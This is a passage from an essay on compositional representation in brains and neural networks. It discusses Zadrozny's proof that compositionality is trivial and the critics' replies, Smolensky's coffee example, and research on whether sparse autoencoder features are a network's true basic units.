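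They tested whether the activity for a new combination was the sum of the patterns for its parts, for example cyan plus crab for a cyan crab. The later journal article by Liang, Glitz and colleagues, *Distinct roles of hippocampus and neocortex in symbolic compositional generalization*, reports that such sums predicted activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the primary visual cortex. The ventromedial prefrontal result is the most informative, because activity in the other two regions followed the layout of possible answers. Any location is a distance across plus a distance up, so a region that represented only the answer's location could also pass the test.

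In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the rules for colour and shape had parallel directions. The step from crab to whale, for example, could resemble the step from yellow to cyan. The patterns for individual colours and shapes still differed in other dimensions. The scans can't show whether the two rules also shared cells, because each measurement covers a great many neurons. The colour and shape appeared together but belonged to one object, so neither could be bound to the wrong object. The study is good evidence that brains add parts together, but it doesn't show how they keep two coloured shapes apart.

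Brains may also assemble parts over time. In *Human hippocampal ripples coordinate planning sequences and compositional representations in neocortex*, He, Wang and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 28 people with epilepsy who were solving Lego-like building puzzles. They link ripples, short bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus, to sequences that combine familiar elements in new ways. If the elements are active one after another, the same cells could serve several of them without confusion, as in the model that points.

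Recordings of single neurons provide the clearest case of separation by cells. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, had people compare pictures in different contexts. They found that one population of neurons represented the content and another the context, and that coordinated activity between the two supported memory for an item in its context. Content and context therefore have separate cells, as roles do when each has its own register. But different pictures may still share cells, which Pineda's condition would forbid if the pictures were the basic words.

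## Is there one correct set of basic units?

Every position so far assumes that a system has a definite set of basic units. Pineda's condition applies only to basic words, and the tests on GPT-OSS and on image models started from lists of parts the researchers chose. If several lists would work equally well, there may be no single answer to whether the parts share memory.

### A proof that compositionality is trivial

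Compositionality, the principle that the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole, cannot by itself pick out the basic units. In *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), Wlodek Zadrozny proved that we can replace any language's meanings with new ones that obey the principle and still let us recover the old ones.

Take "high wall" and "high seas". The high seas are the open sea, and their height has nothing to do with it, so "high" doesn't seem to contribute the same meaning to both phrases. Zadrozny makes the new meaning of "high" a table:

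| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| The word "high" | Old meaning of "high" |
| New meaning of "wall" | New meaning of "high wall" |
| New meaning of "seas" | New meaning of "high seas" |

Every other expression gets a table too. If m(s) is the old meaning of an expression s and μ(s) is its table, the tables satisfy

μ(s t) = μ(s)(μ(t)),

so looking up the table for "seas" in the table for "high" gives the meaning of "high seas". They also satisfy

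μ(s)(s) = m(s),

so looking up an expression in its own table returns its old meaning. For a phrase like "very very", the table for "very" has to be one of its own inputs. Standard set theory doesn't allow this, so Zadrozny used a version that does.

The proof works for any choice of parts. Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, notes that we could even assign meanings to the letters of the alphabet and make the meaning of every sentence a function of its letters. "Cat" would then be made of three basic units. So compositionality alone doesn't determine whether the basic units of English are words or letters.

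### Why the critics were not persuaded

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, argues that the theorem avoids the problem instead of solving it. Only synonyms can make a language fail the test of compositionality, so a language without synonyms passes automatically. We can therefore get the same result much more simply by making each expression's new meaning the pair of the expression and its old meaning.

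The sign #, which counts symbols, gives different values for the synonyms "5" and "2 + 3", and this conflicts with compositionality. We can remove the conflict by saying that "5" means ⟨"5", 5⟩ and "2 + 3" means ⟨"2 + 3", 5⟩, so that they are no longer synonyms. But our only reason to think they differ in meaning is that we want to save compositionality.

Ali Kazmi and Jeffry Pelletier objected in 1998 that the tables aren't meanings in the original sense. According to Lappin and Zadrozny's *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Kazmi and Pelletier pointed out that we could recover the old meanings just as well if every expression meant itself. Josh Dever, in *Compositionality as Methodology* (1999), called the new meanings "occult" and argued that the ordinary ones play no part in the composition.

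Lappin and Zadrozny reply that one version of the tables does preserve synonymy, provided that synonyms are expressions we can swap everywhere without changing any meaning. If two expressions fail this test, every compositional theory has to give them different meanings. This is correct, but if the old meanings made "5" and "2 + 3" synonyms in a language with #, they weren't compositional, and the theorem doesn't change that.

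Theo Janssen had proved a similar result in 1983 by changing the grammar instead of the meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that compositionality constrains a theory only when combined with other assumptions about syntax and meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives an example. We would expect "cow" and "brown cow" to have the same type of meaning, such as a property, so "brown cow" can't just mean a list of two ideas.

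Zadrozny also uses numerals to show how restrictions make compositionality a substantive claim again. If a grammar builds numerals by adding a digit D to the right of a numeral N, the value of the new numeral is 10 × N + D. Zadrozny proves that if the grammar adds digits on the left instead, no polynomial in the values of the digit and the numeral gives the value of the new one. No other function of those values does either, because "5" and "05" both mean five, but putting "1" in front of them gives 15 and 105.

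We can repair the second grammar by letting a numeral mean both its value and its length. The new value is D × 10^length + N, and the new length is one more than the old. This changes the meanings, as Zadrozny's tables do, but one short rule covers every numeral, whereas a table needs an entry for each combination. Zadrozny later proposed a definition based on this difference, in which compositional semantics is the simplest semantics that obeys the principle. By the same standard, words are better atoms of English than letters, because tables for letters would have to include the whole dictionary.

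The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that evidence could settle such questions even for whole words. A linguist who hears a foreign word whenever a rabbit appears might translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", and adjust the rest of the translation to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Compositionality* discusses a theorem by the logician Wilfrid Hodges that seems to limit this freedom. Suppose we know the meanings of enough sentences for every expression to occur in at least one of them, and synonyms among these sentences are interchangeable. Then we can extend the meanings to the whole language in exactly one way such that two expressions are synonyms if and only if swapping them never changes the meaning of a larger expression. But according to the entry, using the theorem against Quine requires further, questionable assumptions. The theorem also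 takes the grammar as given, so it doesn't determine how to divide sentences into parts.

### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

Even if we fix the set of words, a word may not bring the same meaning to every phrase. Smolensky showed why the representation of coffee might vary with context by imagining a network that represents a cup with coffee by small features such as "upright container", "finger-sized handle", "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". Subtracting the features of a cup without coffee leaves the hot liquid, the smell and the contact with porcelain. These remaining features represent coffee, but only coffee in a cup. The same subtraction might leave brown granules for a can of coffee and beans for a coffee tree.

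A classicist can reply that "coffee" means the same in all these phrases, and that we think of granules or beans because of what we know about cans and trees. Someone who learns that coffee contains caffeine can apply this fact to the cup, the can and the tree, which is easiest to explain if all three involve the same concept.

Philosophers of language have a more precise way to combine a fixed meaning with a varying one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the character of a word, which is a rule, from its content on a particular occasion. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the person using it, so its content changes with the speaker. This distinction is harder to apply to "dog spoon", which at a child's party could mean the spoon with a picture of a dog or the one the dogs have licked. Neither "dog" nor "spoon" seems to have a rule that would produce this difference.

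The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses chess notation, in which "Nb5" records that a knight moved to b5 but not where it came from. Players can usually work this out from the earlier moves. We could say that "N" refers to a particular knight, depending on the position, or that "N" just means "knight" and the players work out which one moved. Both analyses make the notation compositional, and players can follow a game equally well under either.

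The same choice arises with vectors. Suppose a network represents coffee as (3, 1, 0) in a cup, (3, 0, 1) in a can and (3, −1, −1) on a tree. Smolensky could call these three related representations. A classicist could say that coffee is always (3, 0, 0), their average, and that the rest is association. Both descriptions give the same vectors, so only an experiment that changes one part and leaves the other alone could show whether the network treats the two parts differently. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues could use the same vector for a word in a given role across many sentences, so in those simple tasks the constant part seems to account for much of the network's behavior.

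### Searching for a network's own units

A trained network comes with no grammar or dictionary, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to propose its units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* explains how this works. An encoder turns the network's activity x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, and so on, most of which are zero. A decoder has a direction dᵢ for each feature and tries to rebuild the activity as

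x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared error in x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of fᵢ|dᵢ|, which favours descriptions with few active features.

This penalty can favour the wrong units. Suppose a network represents a red square by adding a vector for "red" to one for "square", both of length 1 and at right angles, and does the same for blue squares and for circles. An autoencoder with four features could describe these pictures in two ways:

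| Features | Active for a red square | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | Red and square, at strength 1 | 2 |
| One for each coloured shape | Red square, at strength √2 | 1.41 |

An autoencoder could rebuild the activity exactly using either separate colour and shape features or one feature for each coloured shape, but training would push it towards the coloured shapes because their sparsity penalty is lower. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 features would be too few to give each of the 100 combinations its own, but 100 would be enough. The units an autoencoder finds therefore depend partly on its size.

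*Scaling Monosemanticity* compared autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder became two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest, which researchers call feature splitting. But the share of features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens also rose with size, from 2% to 35% to 65%. The researchers acknowledged that they had no definitive way to judge which set of features was best.

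A narrow feature can also replace a broader one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S but stayed inactive for "short", because a feature specific to "short" had absorbed that information. The penalty explains this too. It would be 2 for using both features if their directions were orthogonal, but only 1.41 for a single feature whose direction combines them. A researcher who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the network didn't represent the first letter of "short".

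*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether these features are a network's basic units. A canonical set would be unique and complete, and its members would be atomic, meaning that they don't break down into others. The researchers trained autoencoders with between 768 and about 98,000 features on the language model GPT-2, then moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, which showed that it was incomplete. Others mostly duplicated existing features and could replace them.

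"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from a first. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke down the direction for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These descriptions accounted for about 55% of the variation in the directions. Many features therefore have recognisable parts, but the remaining 45% leaves open whether "Einstein" also contains something that the parts don't supply.

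The features an autoencoder learns can even depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those values. In one case, with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Autoencoders with the penalty described above learned more consistent features across runs than those that limit the number of active features directly.

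### Circles and curves

All these methods look for directions, but some units may have another shape. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees, whether from Monday to Wednesday or from Saturday to Monday. Experiments that moved a model's representation of a day around the circle gave evidence that the model uses the circle to calculate with days.

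We could describe the circle as seven features, one for each day, or as one feature with an angle. The list of seven doesn't explain why the same turn always means "two days later". The angle does, but it takes up two dimensions and isn't a single direction.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a similar case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of how many characters it has written in a line to break the line in time. It represents the counts along a curve, and sparse features divide this curve into overlapping stretches, with each feature active for a range of counts. The researchers use both descriptions because individual features are easier to trace through the network and the curve makes the calculation easier to understand.

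### Relations that look like features

A search for features can also mistake a relation for a new concept. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider a network that has to distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck. It could represent an ordered pair as

z = x + Ay,

where A is a matrix that moves the second animal's vector to a different direction. Let "duck" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "capybara" (0, 1, 0, 0), and let A move the first two numbers into the last two places. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0).

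A sparse autoencoder trained on many such pairs would probably find four features, because "duck on top" and "duck underneath" have different directions. But the network has only two animals and one relation. Wattenberg and Viégas call the additional directions echo features. Lists of three would produce three versions of every concept. If a network used Smolensky's tensor products with 100 fillers and five roles, the same method could find 500 features, although they can all be built from 100 filler vectors and five role vectors.

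Echoes could also mislead someone who wants to control a model. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous word's vector to each word's vector. If the previous word is toxic, a readout might detect the toxicity from the copy. But if the model's next word depends more on the toxicity of the current word, removing the copy will have little effect. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this could help explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour often differs from the best one for changing it.

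They also warn of the opposite mistake, overlooking a relation because it has no meaning as a feature. For example, a search for meaningful directions could miss the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found, because a tag doesn't stand for anything in the world.

Wattenberg and Viégas present these effects as possibilities and don't say how common they are in real networks. If echoes do occur, we could recognise them by estimating A from some concepts and using it to predict the echoes of others. McCoy and colleagues apply the same principle when they test on combinations left out of the fitting. Such predictions require a rule relating the concepts, which a list of unrelated features doesn't include.

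### What follows if several descriptions fit

Finding units that don't break down further wouldn't prove that they are the only possible set. Each of van Gelder's Gödel numbers has only one prime factorisation. But among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be split further.

If there is no fact about what a network's atoms are, there is also no fact about whether its memory is determinate, since that depends on what the basic words are. But the disagreements between autoencoders don't establish that there is no fact about the atoms. In the example of the coloured shapes, we know that the network adds colours to shapes because we built it that way, and an autoencoder may still return the combinations. The penalty causes this mistake, so the mistake isn't evidence about whether the network has atoms.

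A pluralist would accept different descriptions for different purposes. Leask and colleagues recommend something similar when they suggest choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task. For example, "Einstein" could be the right unit for tracing how a model answers a question about relativity, while "scientist" and "Germany" could be the right ones for explaining its mistakes about a similar person. These descriptions don't conflict. But pluralism doesn't make all descriptions equally good, since the predictions they lead to can be wrong. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, could have found that the units they used in GPT-OSS didn't correctly predict the effects of their edits.

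Causal tests can rule out many lists of units and may sometimes leave only one. If changing the vector for "red" to the vector for "blue" has the right effect on squares, circles and shapes that weren't used to calculate the change, treating colours as separate units explains more than listing coloured shapes does. For the days of the week, a similar test checks whether one rotation moves every day forward by the same amount. But an experiment can't distinguish two descriptions that predict the same result for every possible change. As with Smolensky's linear networks, a change of coordinates may alter which units we describe without altering what the network does.

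### Symbols and their users

*Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is a mistake to look for symbols by inspecting a representation alone. It follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a symbol is something that means something to someone. For example, a flag stands for a particular country because people agree that it does, not because of its cotton or dye, and they could agree that it stands for a different one.

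Pineda thinks that only people interpret what an artificial computer does, but Santoro and colleagues accept that a machine could itself become a symbol user, by degrees. They propose to judge this from its behaviour. A symbol user should be able to learn existing conventions, invent new ones, change them for a purpose and explain why it uses them. They judged the language models of 2021, which were much weaker than today's, to be good at learning conventions, but found little evidence that the models would create or revise them to achieve a goal.

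On this view, a direction that researchers label "Einstein" is a symbol for the researchers, but it would take further evidence to show whether it is also one for the model. Fodor and Pylyshyn use the word differently. Their symbols need a process that responds to their physical structure, but they don't need anyone to understand them. A classicist could therefore accept everything that Santoro and colleagues say about behaviour and still ask what format makes it possible. Santoro and colleagues explicitly do not tie symbol use to discrete tokens or any other type of representation, so a network with overlapping vectors could meet their criteria, and having a separate cell for every symbol would not guarantee that a machine meets them.
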